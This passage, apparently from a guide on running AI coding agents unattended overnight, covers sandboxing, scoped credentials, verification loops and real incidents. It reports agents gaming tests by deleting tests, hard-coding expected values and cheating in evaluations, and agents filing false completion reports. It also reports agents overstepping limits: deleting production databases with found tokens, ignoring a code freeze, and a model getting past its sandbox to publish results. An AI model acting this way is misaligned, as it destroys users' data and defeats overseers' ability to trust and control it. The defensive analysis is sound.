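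Shared folders also create a risk that lasts after the run ends. By default, Docker's tool gives the agent write access to the current project folder. The agent could leave a Git hook there, a small program that Git runs whenever someone commits. When the developer commits the night's work in the morning, the hook runs outside the sandbox with the developer's full rights. Docker notes that hooks don't appear in Git's list of changes, so a developer who reviews every changed line will still miss them.

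A spare computer is a low-tech version of the same idea. Holloran uses a Mac mini this way, and it also stays awake all night. It protects the files on his main machine as long as he doesn't copy them across. But a spare computer needs logins to be useful, and each login gives the agent access to part of what the developer was trying to isolate. The computer also sits on the home network, where it may be able to reach other devices.

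Hosted sandboxes keep the agent off the developer's computer. Anthropic's cloud sessions run in virtual machines that can reach only a default list of internet addresses, and the user's GitHub token stays outside the machine. Codex's cloud version makes configured secrets available while it sets up the project, then removes them and disconnects the network before the agent starts. Disconnecting the network removes much of the danger of prompt injection because the agent can't send data out, but it also prevents the agent from looking anything up online.

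No form of isolation keeps data from the model's provider. The agent sends whatever it reads to Anthropic or OpenAI for processing, whether it runs in a virtual machine or directly on a laptop.

### Limited credentials and a repository with nothing to steal

For jobs that require a login, Willison recommends credentials for a test environment, where damage stays contained, and a tight budget on any credential that can spend money. He once wanted Claude Code to find out why an application was slow to start on the hosting service Fly.io, and the agent needed to deploy new versions to do so. He created a separate Fly.io organisation for the investigation, capped its budget at $5 and gave the agent a key that worked only there, so the most he could lose was $5 and some throwaway applications.

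Holloran applied the same principle to GitHub when he gave his agents an account that can't merge. Limits like these hold whatever the agent decides, even if an attacker has hijacked it. They take some work to set up, and not every service offers them. A spending cap also doesn't protect data, because copying a customer database costs almost nothing.

In *Code research projects with async coding agents like Claude Code and Codex* (2025), Willison describes keeping separate repositories for agents' research projects, such as comparing the speed of seven Python libraries. He runs the work on hosted services with unrestricted internet access. Hosted agents have restricted network access by default, and he agrees with that default for sensitive code. But he argues that in a new repository with nothing sensitive in it, the developer doesn't have to worry about what the agent does and can let it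 install and look up whatever it needs.

Willison's argument follows from his three conditions. He removes the private data and leaves the outgoing channel open, whereas most advice on isolation closes that channel, which also severely limits what the agent can do. In one of his projects, an agent failed to make a library run in a new environment because it had no internet access, and a later attempt with access succeeded. OpenAI's *Running Codex safely* explains that the company doesn't give its own agents open-ended outbound access. The two positions are compatible, since OpenAI's agents work on the company's private code.

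Willison's method suits self-contained experiments, but most developers want an agent to work on code they already have. If that code is public, there is little to steal, but an agent that can push to it can still damage it. Willison also keeps a private research repository for work he isn't ready to publish, and an attacker could in principle steal from it because he has given his research repositories full network access. An unrestricted agent on a hosted machine could also attack other people's systems. Still, for an individual with an experiment to run overnight, this seems the best compromise among these methods, because it takes a few minutes to set up and doesn't depend on a classifier being right.

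### What individual developers use

Anthropic has published the most detailed figures. In June 2026, 25% of interactive Claude Code sessions started in bypass mode, and 62% of users had at some point either used the bypass or clicked "don't ask again" for a shell command. Among active users, 49.5% had written their own rule to allow certain shell commands. Anthropic adds that 5% allow any command and another 43% allow a whole interpreter such as Python, which in practice is much the same. The wording leaves it unclear whether these are shares of all users or only of those who wrote rules. If they are shares of those who wrote rules, about 24% of active users (48% of 49.5%) had given their agent almost unlimited use of the shell. If they are shares of all users, almost half had.

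Trębacz and colleagues found that a sizable minority of Codex users inside OpenAI allowed every command starting with `python`. One configuration file always allowed `codex exec --yolo`, which lets a restricted agent start an unrestricted one.

Neither company reports how many people use containers or virtual machines, so the bypass figure can't show how many sessions were dangerous. Anthropic recommends running with the bypass inside a container, and according to Docker's *Claude Code*, Docker's sandbox starts Claude Code with the bypass on by default, so some of the 25% were presumably well isolated. Willison wrote in September 2025 that most people who run without approvals take the risk and hope to catch mistakes in time, but this was his impression, not a count.

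The June figures also leave out scripted runs and predate the new default. A developer who leaves an open session working overnight now gets the classifier by default. Someone who starts a shell loop with `claude -p` still has to pick a mode, and many of the 2025 scripts that people copy already contain the bypass.

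## How tests and stop conditions replace the developer's judgement

Permission settings and isolation limit the damage an agent can do overnight, but they don't ensure that its work is good. In a watched session, the developer reads changes, tries the program and tells the agent when to stop. Before an unattended run, the developer has to turn as much of that judgement as possible into commands and leave the rest to a model.

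### Backpressure

Huntley borrows the engineering term "backpressure", meaning resistance to a flow, for anything that automatically rejects bad code before the loop builds on it. His examples are tests, builds, type systems, static analysers and security scanners. A type checker, for instance, can report without running the program that a function expects a number but receives text.

Every command returns an exit code, a number that is zero if the command succeeded. A failed check returns another number and prints an error, which the agent uses to revise the code. In the household spending program, a session might change the loading function so that amounts arrive as numbers instead of text. A type checker would list every place that still expects text. Without the checker, a missed one could stay hidden until somebody ran the affected command. Some languages don't check types before a program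 runs, and Huntley warns that looping in one of them without adding a checker leads to "a bonfire of outcomes".

In a later post, *don't waste your back pressure*, Huntley recommends an essay by his friend Moss, who argues that automatic feedback has let projects give agents longer tasks. *backpressure is all you need*, by another developer, describes how, without such feedback, a person reviews each result and types corrections. Some developers install a review bot and then paste its comments into the coding agent, which makes the developer "an expensive clipboard". Neither is possible overnight, when the developer is away.

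It matters whether the agent or the script runs the check. Huntley leaves it to the agent. Osmani's *Self-Improving Coding Agents* (2026) describes a stricter setup in which the script runs the type checker and other tools after the agent writes its code, and continues only if they succeed. Osmani also suggests stopping the run if a change is much larger than expected or touches critical files outside the task.

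In a company project, Nicholas Carlini, a researcher at Anthropic, ran 16 looped agents for two weeks to write a C compiler, a program that turns C code into something a computer can run. He writes in *Building a C compiler with a team of parallel Claudes* that most of his effort went into the tests and feedback around the agents. Late in the project, new features frequently broke old ones, so he added an automatic pipeline to reject commits that broke existing features. He concluded that the verifier has to be nearly perfect, or Claude will solve the wrong problem.

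### Deciding when to stop

A loop also needs a rule for when to stop. Hansen's *Ship Features in Your Sleep with Ralph Loops* describes one he used on side projects. An agent divides the work into small tasks and saves them in a file, each with acceptance criteria and a `passes` field set to false. Each session handles one task and changes its field to true once the checks pass. When every task has passed, the agent replies with COMPLETE. The script stops when it finds that word, or after 50 sessions.

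Hansen puts most of the effort into the criteria. A good criterion specifies a command that must succeed or something visible, such as a menu on a particular page. The agent has no way to test a criterion like "Feature works correctly".

However, his script never runs those commands itself. The agent runs the tests, records the results and announces that it has finished, and the script only searches the agent's output for a word. A reply containing "INCOMPLETE" would also match. Osmani's version looks for the word inside a special tag, which prevents most accidental matches, but the loop still stops because the agent claims to have finished.

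Anthropic used a similar list in an experiment to stop agents from declaring a half-built project done. ZenML's *Long-Running Agent Harness for Multi-Context Software Development* reports that an agent listed over 200 features for a copy of the claude.ai website, all marked as not yet passing. Anthropic stored the list as JSON because the model was less likely to tamper with it than with ordinary text. The prompt also told the agent that removing or editing tests was unacceptable.

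A developer who wakes up to a stopped loop needs to know why it stopped. Macedo, a researcher at the Instituto Federal de Goiás in Brazil, proposed in July 2026 that every loop should end in one of five named states: success, no-op, blocked, stalled or exhausted. For the spending program, success means all the commands pass their tests, and a no-op means the plan was already empty. The loop is blocked if it needs something it can't get, such as a login, stalled if several rounds bring no progress, and exhausted when it reaches its limit on sessions or spending. Macedo's main rule is that an error or an exhausted budget never counts as success. Hansen's script can distinguish success from exhaustion, but it would keep starting sessions until the cap whether the loop was blocked or stalled.

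*The Kitchen Loop* (Roy, 2026) describes a loop that switches to monitoring and alerts its operator if it produces nothing for ten iterations in a row. This happened when all the remaining tasks needed changes in a codebase that the agents couldn't reach. A Ralph loop would probably have built something else instead. Roy's system has five such safeguards, but two of them only warn the operator, so they have no effect until someone reads the warning.

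### Separating the maker from the checker

When no command can check the work, a model has to judge it. Osmani says the most useful structural decision in a loop is to have one agent write the code and another check it, because the model that wrote it is "way too nice grading its own homework". Macedo cites research in which a model that graded its own work gave itself rising scores while the quality stalled or fell.

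Anthropic also ran its own comparison of a single agent with a system that separates building from checking, and described it on its engineering blog. In that system, one agent planned an application, a second built it, and a third clicked through the running program as a user would. Before each stage, the builder and the checker agreed on what "done" would mean, and one stage had 27 criteria. Given the same one-sentence request for a game-making tool, the single agent produced a game that did not respond to the controls. The three-agent system produced a working game, but it cost over 20 times as much.

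In early runs the checker found real faults, decided they weren't serious, and approved the work anyway. The engineer read its logs for judgements he disagreed with and rewrote its instructions, and it took several rounds of this before its grading seemed reasonable. Even then it missed bugs in parts of the program that it hadn't explored. A developer who adds a second model to a loop and never reads its logs may therefore have a checker that approves nearly everything. The engineer also found that, with a newer model, the checker was worth its cost only for tasks that the builder could not do reliably alone.

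It also matters what the checker can see. The model that judges a `/goal` condition in Claude Code reads only the conversation, so it can see test output only if the agent has run the tests. Otherwise, it has to rely on the agent's own account.

Roy's system separates building from testing much more strictly. The agent that builds a feature must also write a test card, a list of exact commands and expected outputs that any user could follow. A fresh agent then receives only the card, without the code or the original request. Roy uses the weakest model available for this, because a stronger one might work out what a vague card meant, and the vagueness would go unnoticed. The testing agent may not edit the product, and the system checks for changed files afterwards.

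He introduced this after an agent built a service for testing trading strategies. All 38 unit tests, which each check one small piece of code, passed, but nobody had started the service and sent it a request. When someone did, it accepted the job and failed immediately, because the agent had never connected the data it needed. A card for this feature would have to include starting the service and getting a result, so the checker would find the fault on its first attempt.

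Roy reports more than 1,094 merged pull requests and no regressions. He counts only regressions that his own automatic checks detected, so there may be others that the checks missed.

### Macedo's verification ladder

Macedo arranges verifiers in five levels, with the most reproducible at the top. He then read fifty loops in the Loop Library, a public catalogue, and recorded the level each mainly relied on.

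| Level | What decides | Example for the spending program | Loops |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A fixed result, such as an exit code or expected output | `spend total` prints the right sum for a known list | 25 |
| 2 | A rule about the text | Every saved expense has exactly three columns | 10 |
| 3 | Results from real use, which arrive late | A month of real receipts adds up | 3 |
| 4 | A model scoring against written criteria | A model judges whether the error messages are clear | 11 |
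| 5 | A person | The developer tries it in the morning | 1 |

70% of the loops rely mainly on the two strongest levels, 22% on a model as judge, and one loop on a human. Macedo advises being honest about which level a loop is on: "do not pretend that level 4 is level 1". Most of the eleven loops with a model as judge at least use a separate agent or critic to do the judging.

These percentages call for caution because Macedo coded all fifty loops alone, from a single catalogue, and had to infer some entries from ambiguous text. Another reader might well classify the loops differently, because Macedo gives "assertion" as an example of level 1 and "tests" as an example of level 3, and most tests consist of assertions. The catalogue also gives recipes without recording what happened when somebody ran them. Few of the loops are ready to run unattended. A person has to start 78% of them, and 36%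 include a point where a person must approve something, usually a destructive or financial action.

Macedo's ladder also does not account for whether a check tests the right thing. Roy's 38 unit tests were level 1 verification, fast and repeatable, but they passed on a service that did not work. Macedo ranks human review last because it is not automatic, though a person would have been the first to notice this fault.

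His remedy is to confirm that the verifier fails on the broken code before it passes on the repaired code. Roy similarly tests the quality checks on a system that produces trading signals by feeding in deliberately bad examples. For more than 70 iterations, the checks caught only a third of the examples that were true but stale, and a panel of three models judged them inconsistently. After Roy wrote the failure patterns down as fixed rules, the checks caught every example.

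### How a suite passes when the code is wrong

A verifier that only compiles the code does not catch the placeholders Huntley and Sumner found. A test suite should catch them, but the agent can usually change the tests too. Hansen has had agents quietly delete or skip tests they could not fix, which made the claim "all tests pass" true. Osmani has seen a milder form of this, and in *Agent Harness Engineering* he says his reviewing agent now blocks any change that comments out a test.

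*TDFlow* (2025) lists other ways to make tests pass without fixing the code. An agent can change what a test expects, change the settings so that fewer tests run, add code that works only during testing, or return the exact values that the tests check for. If the household program's only test for `total` expects 42.50, a function that always returns 42.50 passes it.

A test can be worthless even when the agent hasn't cheated. *SWE Atlas* (2026), a benchmark of the tests agents write, breaks the code on purpose and reruns the tests. In one example, it replaced a whole function for processing email with a line that returns zero. GPT-5.4's test still passed because it covered a case in which the function had nothing to do, so zero was the right answer. A better test would have used unread messages and confirmed that the function marked them as read. More broadly, *SWE Atlas* found that agents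 test what a function should do, but rarely what it should leave unchanged.

Agents also rely more on mocks, stand-ins that imitate another part of the system during a test. A test that uses a mock database can pass even if the program fails with the real one. *Are Coding Agents Generating Over-Mocked Tests?* (2026) found that 36% of the agents' test commits added mocks, compared with 26% of other test commits. Within the same repositories, the figures were 36% and 28%. Mocks are often legitimate, so the higher rate doesn't prove that agents' tests are bad, but it is a reason to look at them more closely.

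An agent can pass every check without delivering what the developer asked for. In *Building to the Test* (2026), researchers asked agents to build a reusable library. Agents that could run the hidden tests while working put the tested behaviour into a throwaway demonstration, and left the library unused or didn't write it at all. Agents without the tests also fell short, building too little of the library.

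Carlini's compiler shows a subtler version of this problem. It builds the Linux operating system and passes 99% of most compiler test suites. Chris Lattner, who created the compiler toolkit LLVM, reviewed the code and was generally impressed. But Willison (2026), in *The Claude C Compiler*, quotes him as saying that several design choices suggest "optimization toward passing tests rather than building general abstractions". This may not matter for a one-off program, but it matters a great deal if the developer plans to extend the code, because the next feature will need things the tests didn't cover.

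### METR's three estimates for one model

When METR (2026) evaluated OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in June, the model sometimes passed a check without doing the task. METR defines cheating as exploiting bugs in the test environment or using methods that the task forbids, and it detected more cheating by GPT-5.6 Sol than by any public model it had tested in the same harness. In one case, the model hid code in its intermediate submissions that revealed the hidden tests. In another, it extracted source code containing the expected answer. The model's 50% time horizon, measured in skilled human time, depends on which attempts count as completed.

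| How METR treated the cheating attempts | Estimated 50% time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| As failures, its usual method | About 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Left out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| As successes | Over 270 hours | Not given |

The highest of the three estimates is about 24 times the lowest, though all three come from the same attempts. The middle estimate is very uncertain because leaving out the attempts with cheating also removed all the data for several of the longest and most informative tasks. METR does not consider any of the three a robust measure of what the model can do, and it suspects that prompt wording affects how often a model cheats.

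The tasks were tests with hidden answers. The household program has no hidden answers, so an individual's agent has fewer opportunities to cheat in these particular ways. But a shell loop that checks only the exit code counts every pass as a success, as did the method that produced the 270-hour figure. METR had people and tools looking for cheating, while a sleeping developer has neither and can't tell from the loop's log the next morning whether a pass was honest.

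METR did the evaluation under a confidentiality agreement, and OpenAI had to approve the post before publication. METR says it changed no conclusions because of the review. The post reports that OpenAI's model cheated and concealed misbehaviour, so the review doesn't seem to have protected the company much.

### False reports of completion

An agent's closing message is often the first thing a developer reads in the morning, and for a loop like Hansen's it is also the stop condition. Several studies from 2026 show that these messages are unreliable. *Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents* (2026) examined 339 false or unsupported claims, including misreported observations, evidence credited to the wrong source, faulty explanations and overstated success. One agent reported that it had repaired a database's setup, but its routine threw away every command it was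 supposed to send to the database. The study also warns that confident closing language can sway models acting as judges. A second model that reads only the summary is therefore weak protection.

*How Coding Agents Fail Their Users* (2026), a study of 20,574 real sessions, describes a developer who asked an agent to check, item by item, whether a task was finished and working. The agent replied that all ten parts were in place. The developer caught the false report one turn later, after trying the feature and immediately getting an error about a missing database column. In an overnight loop, the agent would have removed the task from the plan, and later sessions would have had no reason to look at it again.

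Coding agents' admissions of failure seem more reliable than their claims of success. *AgentSWE* (2026), a benchmark in which agents build or improve other agents, compared agents' final reports with the record of each run. Nine reports were unsupported, and all nine claimed completion. None of the 21 reports that admitted partial completion or failure contradicted the record. In several of the unsupported reports, the agent said its code worked although it had edited the code after its last test and never run the final version. The numbers are small, but they suggest that a developer can usually believe an agent that admits failure, and should rerun the checks on the final files when it claims success.

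Nobody has established why this happens. *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents* (2026) found that agents often left requested work undone and commonly gave misleading reports about it. The paper proposes, but did not test, that training rewards work that looks complete without reliably distinguishing it from work that is complete. OpenAI has given a similar reason for false claims by its older model o3, and Huntley has a similar theory about placeholders.

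### Twelve sessions that never started

A report can be false even when no agent wrote it. The developer Alkis Yuvanelis has a scheduled job that starts coding agents overnight, pushes their commits to a server and writes him a report. He had recently rebuilt it so that he would wake up to merge requests, another name for pull requests. One morning, he writes in *While the human's away, do the agents slip into foul play?* (2026), the report's headline said it had been a quiet night and no project had tasks ready. Below that, twelve lines told him that an agent had committed work but the push had failed, so he should push it himself.

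No agent had run. The Claude program had moved to a different location the day before, and the command to launch it failed with a "not found" error. The job checked only once a minute whether an agent was still running, so each failed launch appeared in the record as a one-minute session.

The job then checked whether the session had produced anything by comparing the latest commit on the agent's branch with the latest commit on the server's copy of that branch. A difference was supposed to mean there was unpushed work. But every agent got a new branch, which had no copy on the server yet, so Git returned an error. The script discarded the error and used the word "none" in place of the server's commit identifier. No commit identifier equals "none", so the comparison always found a difference, which the script treated as evidence of work.

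The job then handled the unpushed work as he had designed it to. It tried to push from a folder that he had deliberately barred from pushing, failed, added a line to the report and deleted the branch. Because nothing marked the tasks as attempted, the two projects with tasks qualified again in the next round. Six rounds of two sessions reached the cap of twelve, and a seventh round started no sessions. The twelve one-minute waits account for 720 of the job's 726 seconds. The headline was wrong for a separate reason. The script apparently counted sessions in one shell process and chose the headline in another, where the count was still zero.

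The failure had already occurred two nights earlier, when the rebuilt job first ran. Twelve real coding sessions received the same "push failed" line, and Yuvanelis did not question it. He has no record of whether those sessions left commits. If they did, the job may have deleted them along with the branches. He had required a nightly report so that he would know the job had died if one was missing, but this safeguard did not catch the failure because the report still arrived on time.

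The repair saves the branch's commit before the agent starts and compares it with the commit afterwards. If nothing has changed and the session lasted less than 30 seconds, the job reports a failed start and doesn't retry. Yuvanelis tested the new check with a command that doesn't exist, a command that makes a commit, and one that succeeds instantly without doing anything. The check wrongly reported the last one as a failed start. It also doesn't show why an agent that ran for several minutes committed nothing. An agent wrote the repair during the next night's run, which still used the old script, and the following night the job opened its first two merge requests.

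Yuvanelis's comparison would sit on the top level of Macedo's ladder because it always gives the same answer for the same input, and no model was involved in the mistake. He missed the mistake because he had never tested the comparison on a case with no work to do. He advises trying a status check on a night that should produce a different result. This takes a few minutes and would also expose a reviewing agent that approves everything.

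### How one missed defect spreads

Every verifier misses some defects, and a long run gives it many chances to do so. Suppose, for illustration, that a loop makes 40 commits in a night and each has a 5% chance of containing a defect that no check detects. If the commits are independent, the chance that all 40 are free of such defects is only 13% (0.95^40). At a 1% chance per commit, it is 67% (0.99^40).

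Real commits are not independent, because later sessions build on earlier ones. Suppose the comma bug in the spending program had escaped notice. The session that builds `total` would read the wrong column for the damaged amounts. It might add a special case to correct the sums, along with a test for it. Repairing the original bug would then make that test fail, and a later session could reasonably undo the repair. Huntley's habit of writing down why each test exists would make this worse, since the note would describe the mistake as intended behavior.

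In *FeatureArc* (2026), a benchmark in which agents add features to the same code in stages, agents ended 73.8% of the stages with their own tests passing, but only 52.7% of those stages passed the benchmark's hidden tests. Across all stages, 50.4% passed the hidden tests, so the agents' own test results were almost useless for predicting whether a stage would pass. After a failed stage, only 24.5% of the stages where the agents' own tests passed also passed the hidden tests. The agents didn't notice their earlier error in 94.9% of the stages that followed a failure, and they spent no larger a share of their work on testing. Some of the drop may be due to difficult projects, which produce more failures at every stage, but inherited errors are a natural explanation for much of it.

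In the illustration, this raises the average number of defects on the 87% of nights that have any, while the chance of a defect-free night stays at 13%. If each commit independently has a 5% chance of being defective, a night averages two defective commits. If the chance instead rises to 25% once the first defect is in the code, the average is about 6.5. The first defect is more likely than not to arrive by the 14th of the 40 commits, which leaves at least 26 at the higher rate.

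Carlini found that running the whole test suite after every commit helps, but this catches only defects that some test can detect. Shortening the run also helps, and doesn't require better tests. Hansen advises beginners to cap their first loops at 10 sessions, not 100. If each session makes one commit, and each commit has a 5% chance of containing an undetected defect, a run of 10 sessions has a 60% chance of producing no such defects, while a run of 100 has less than a 1% chance.

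## Accidents and unauthorised actions in long runs

A developer can undo a bad commit the next morning, but most of the accidents that developers have made public since mid-2025 affected things Git does not protect, such as live databases, cloud accounts and files with no second copy. These accidents are limited evidence of the dangers of unattended runs, because the owner was at the keyboard in the best documented of them, and in others it is unclear whether the owner was present.

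### A deletion with the owner at the keyboard

On the evening of 26 February 2026, Alexey Grigorev, an engineer who runs the DataTalks.Club course platform, was using Claude Code to move a different website to Amazon's cloud, as he recounts in *How I Dropped Our Production Database*. He managed his servers with Terraform, a program that creates and deletes cloud resources to match a written description and records everything it controls in a state file. The agent advised him to keep the new site separate from the course platform, but he combined them to save perhaps $5 to $10 a month.

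Grigorev had recently changed computers and left the state file on the old one. Without it, Terraform treated the account as empty and started to build everything a second time. Grigorev noticed the long list of new resources, stopped the agent and told it to delete only the duplicates. Meanwhile, he fetched the state file from the old computer. The agent unpacked his archive and replaced the current state file with the old one, so Terraform was now managing the live course platform. The agent then said it would run `terraform destroy`, because Terraform should remove what Terraform had created. This seemed logical to Grigorev, and he let it run. The command deleted the platform's servers, its network, a database holding two and a half years of students' work, and the automatic backups.

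He found out within minutes, when he checked the platform and it was down. He paid for a higher tier of Amazon support, which adds about 10% to his bill, and the support staff found a snapshot that he could not see in his own account. He had the data back exactly 24 hours after the deletion, including 1,943,200 rows in one table.

The agent could do anything in the cloud account that Terraform could, and the database had no deletion protection or independent backup. Fortune (2026) traces the loss to a small setup mistake on a new laptop. Grigorev blames himself for delegating Terraform commands to the agent. He now reads every plan and runs the destructive commands himself. He also added a nightly job that restores the latest backup and runs a query on it, because he had never tested his old backups from start to finish.

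The case is not evidence about unattended runs, because Grigorev was present, read what the agent was about to do, and agreed. He also supplied the archived file that made the command so destructive. The same deletion during an overnight run would have gone unnoticed until morning, but nobody would have been there to fetch that file.

### Nine seconds at PocketOS

Jer Crane's company, PocketOS, makes reservation and customer-record software for car-rental firms. On Friday 24 April 2026, a Cursor agent running Claude Opus 4.6 was doing a routine job in the company's staging environment, a copy of the system used for testing. Crane describes what followed in *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing*. The agent hit a login problem and searched for another credential, as the agent in the incident from Anthropic's internal log had done. In an unrelated file it found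 an API token, a string that lets a program act on an account. It used the token to delete a storage volume at the hosting company Railway. The volume held the live database, and the deletion took nine seconds.

Crane had created the token to manage web addresses and did not know it could also delete data. He says every Railway token has full powers. Mahmoud Abdelwahab of Railway disagrees, writing in *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that* that narrower tokens existed, but he concedes that Railway's process for creating a token did not make the right choice obvious. Both had an interest in the answer, since Crane was considering legal action and Railway was defending its product. They agree that this token's powers went far beyond what Crane had created it to do.

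A delay before permanent deletion would also have helped. Railway kept a volume's data for 48 hours when a customer deleted it through the website, but deleted the data immediately when a program sent the same request directly. The company has since applied the 48-hour delay to both. That is long enough for a developer who checks the results every morning, but not for one whose agent deletes something at 11 p.m. on Friday and who does not look until Monday.

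Crane does not say whether anyone was watching the agent, but it was a Friday afternoon and he contacted Railway's chief executive within ten minutes, so somebody was evidently nearby. The case is therefore weak evidence about overnight runs. Nine seconds is too short for most people to understand a command and press Escape, so someone watching would probably not have prevented the loss. A permission prompt might have prevented it if the person answering had read the command, and a token that could only manage web addresses certainly would have.

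Crane first restored a backup that was three months old, and his customers spent Saturday reconstructing their bookings from payment records, calendars and emails. On Sunday, Railway recovered the rest of the data. Leib (2026) reports in *'Rogue' AI agent went haywire at tech company* that both Crane and Railway's chief executive say the recovery took 30 minutes once they were in touch.

### The Replit database

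Of the famous cases, the earliest is the closest to a deletion while the owner was away. In July 2025, Jason Lemkin, founder of SaaStr, a community for software entrepreneurs, spent nine days building an app on Replit, a service that writes and hosts software from plain-language requests. According to SaaStr, Replit's agent then deleted the live database, which held records on 1,206 executives and more than 1,196 companies.

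Replit used one database for both testing and live data, which Lemkin had not realised. He had declared a code freeze, and he says he repeated the instruction 11 times in capital letters, but the freeze existed only as text in the conversation and nothing enforced it. Two days after the deletion came to light, he complained online that there was no way to enforce a freeze, and seconds later the agent changed the code again.

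The Register's *Vibe coding service Replit deleted user's production database* (2025) reproduces a post in which Lemkin asks whether Replit deleted the database "between my last session and now". *Cuando la IA borra tu base de datos*, on a blog hosted by the University of Alicante, also describes him returning to the project to find the data gone. So he was probably away when it happened, or at least not reading the output. None of these accounts gives the time of the deletion, so the delay before he noticed could have been minutes or a whole night. This was not a planned unattended run. SaaStr counts more than 100 hours of work with the agent, and most of that was conversation.

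Lemkin recovered the data by rolling the database back. SaaStr says Replit's chief executive announced changes within 72 hours, including separate databases for testing and live use and a mode that lets the agent plan but not edit. *An AI-powered coding tool wiped out a software company's database* (Nolan, 2025) also covers the company's response.

### What agents write after an accident

Lemkin almost didn't try the rollback because the agent had told him that it was impossible and that every version of the database was gone. When Crane asked his agent why it had deleted the volume, it listed the safety rules it had broken and admitted guessing that the deletion would affect only staging. Crane calls this message a confession. It may describe the error correctly, but the model wrote it afterwards, in answer to an angry question, and it is not a record of how the model chose the command.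 The command itself and the token's permissions are safer evidence of what went wrong.

In all three cases, the backups still existed although they appeared to be gone. Grigorev's snapshot was invisible in his account, Railway's website showed Crane's backups as unavailable, and Replit's agent was wrong about the backups. An owner who discovers a loss in the morning should ask the provider whether a backup exists before believing the agent or the provider's website.

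An agent can also report an accident promptly and accurately. In September 2026 a developer posted on Reddit about 11 repair jobs on software for analysing stock-options data. He had told Claude Code to work on copies and leave the originals alone. TechRadar's *'I broke something'* reports that ten jobs went smoothly. In the last, the agent had to rebuild a test folder with 614 Windows junctions, which look like ordinary folders but point to another location, in this case the live files. The agent followed the junctions while cleaning up and deleted about 55,550 files in under two minutes, 48,218 of them live. It then told him to stop and read because it had broken something.

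The deletion also destroyed the stored copies in the project's Git history, so Git could still list thousands of files but not restore them. The developer apparently had no copy on a remote server, and a push to GitHub would have saved most of the work. The agent had been told to leave the original files alone but could still write to them, so the instruction, like Lemkin's freeze, was not enforced. The published account doesn't establish whether the developer was watching or recovered anything. It rests on a single Reddit post, which has since disappeared.

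### Bills that grow while the owner is away

A deletion takes seconds, so the owner's absence mainly delays its discovery, but an agent that nobody stops keeps spending money.

*This CEO caught his AI agent wasting $1,000 in tokens* (Lichtenberg, 2026) describes how Branden Jenkins, who runs the software company Maxio and builds his own agents, checked his phone at dinner and saw that a weekend of coding with Claude had cost $1,000. Mint's *This CEO's AI agent burned $1,000 while he was having dinner* adds that his account automatically bought another $1,000 of tokens whenever the balance ran out. Many of his employees need approval to exceed their spending limits, but he has no such limit. With automatic top-ups off, the run would have stopped when the prepaid balance ran out.

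Jenkins was away from the agent for at least part of the time, so his case supports a claim about unsupervised runs, but the sum was modest and he discovered it the same weekend. He attributes much of the waste to the agent's mistakes, but he also describes chatting with it and letting things get away from him, so he was involved in some of the spending.

Two larger bills have been reported, but the accounts are not very reliable. Both come second-hand from Riley Cross at Auton AI News, a small site. *AI Agent Blows $6,531 AWS Bill Scanning DN42 Hobby Network* (Cross, 2026) reports that somebody asked an agent in May to scan DN42, an experimental network that hobbyists run. The agent rented five large servers from Amazon, although one costing $5 to $10 a month could have done the job. The bill reached $6,531.30 in 24 hours. Amazon reduced it to $1,894, and the operator asked the community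 for donations to cover it. Nobody had set a cost limit or required approval for new servers. Willison's approach to Fly.io, a separate account with a $5 budget, would have prevented the bill.

The other case is far more expensive and harder to assess. *OpenAI Agent Spends $78,000 Unsupervised, Deletes Logs* (Cross, 2026) reports that on 10 July a single prompt to check an interface led a Codex agent to start 826 further tasks. The agent expanded the work to include server code, login systems and releases, and moved to a more expensive model without authorisation. There were no spending caps or alerts, and before anyone noticed, the tasks had used tokens worth an estimated $78,000, or about $94 per task, though this may not be what anyone paid. The agent also reportedly deleted most of its own logs, which would make the account hard to verify even for the person affected.

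| Case | Was anyone watching? | Time to discovery | What came back | Evidence about unattended runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grigorev, February 2026 | Yes | Minutes | All the data, after 24 hours | None |
| PocketOS, April 2026 | Not stated, but somebody was nearby | Under ten minutes | All the data, after about two days | Weak |
| Lemkin, July 2025 | Probably not at that moment | Unknown | The database, by rollback | Partial |
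| Options software, September 2026 | Not stated | Unknown | Unknown | Unclear |
| Jenkins, August 2026 | No, for at least part of the time | The same weekend | Unknown | Good, for a small loss |
| DN42 scan, May 2026 | Apparently not | About a day | About $4,600 off the bill | Good, if the report is accurate |
| Codex tasks, July 2026 | Apparently not | Unknown | Unknown | Good, if the report is accurate |

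The best-sourced cases are the least informative about unattended runs, probably because an owner who was present can describe the commands in order and give the times, as Grigorev does almost by the hour. An owner who was asleep or out has to reconstruct the events from whatever logs remain.

### A long-running model at OpenAI

OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models*, published on 20 July 2026, describes limited internal use of a model designed to work on its own for very long periods. An individual developer has neither the model nor OpenAI's full logs and monitoring, so the case serves here as a comparison.

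One of the model's jobs was the NanoGPT speedrun, a public contest to train a small language model in as few steps as possible. The model found a significant improvement. It had been told to post the results only to Slack, a workplace chat service, but it instead followed the contest's rules, under which entrants submit results as a pull request on GitHub. Although its sandbox was supposed to block outside access, the model kept trying for an hour and then opened a pull request on the public repository. Earlier models had given up on that step.

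The competing instruction was ordinary text in the material the model had to read for the job, not something an attacker had planted. The same conflict can arise in an individual developer's loop whenever a project's contribution guide tells people to publish their changes and the prompt says to keep them local. In a short session the agent might stop at the first obstacle and ask, but a persistent model running overnight has many more chances to get past it.

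OpenAI closed the pull request quickly, but other entrants had already read it. Six successive record-setting submissions cite it, including one by Claude Opus 4.7, which another company was testing on the contest. The leak was harmless and arguably helped the other entrants, but closing the pull request would have been just as ineffective if the model had published a password or a customer list.

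In a second case, the model tried to obtain other systems' private solutions to a problem it was supposed to solve. OpenAI says of this case that each step can look acceptable even though no user would approve the whole sequence. Permission prompts and automatic reviewers that judge one action at a time can miss such a sequence, and most of the safeguards individuals use work this way.

OpenAI paused access to the model and turned the failures into new tests. It also trained the model to retain its instructions better over long runs, after finding that its models did this less well as runs grew longer. It added a monitor that reviews the whole session, not only the latest action. When the monitor detects a possible attempt to get around a user's instruction or a safety boundary, it can pause the session and alert the user, who decides whether to continue. In an overnight run, the session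 would stay paused until morning.

OpenAI then replayed a small set of situations in which the model had misbehaved. The new safeguards caught considerably more of the misconduct, and OpenAI judged everything they missed to be of low severity. One missed command would have ended every process the model was allowed to end on its machine, and it did no harm only because it timed out. The low rating seems wrong for that command, at least for a developer whose other work is running on the same computer. OpenAI restored limited access and reported no serious circumvention in the several weeks since.

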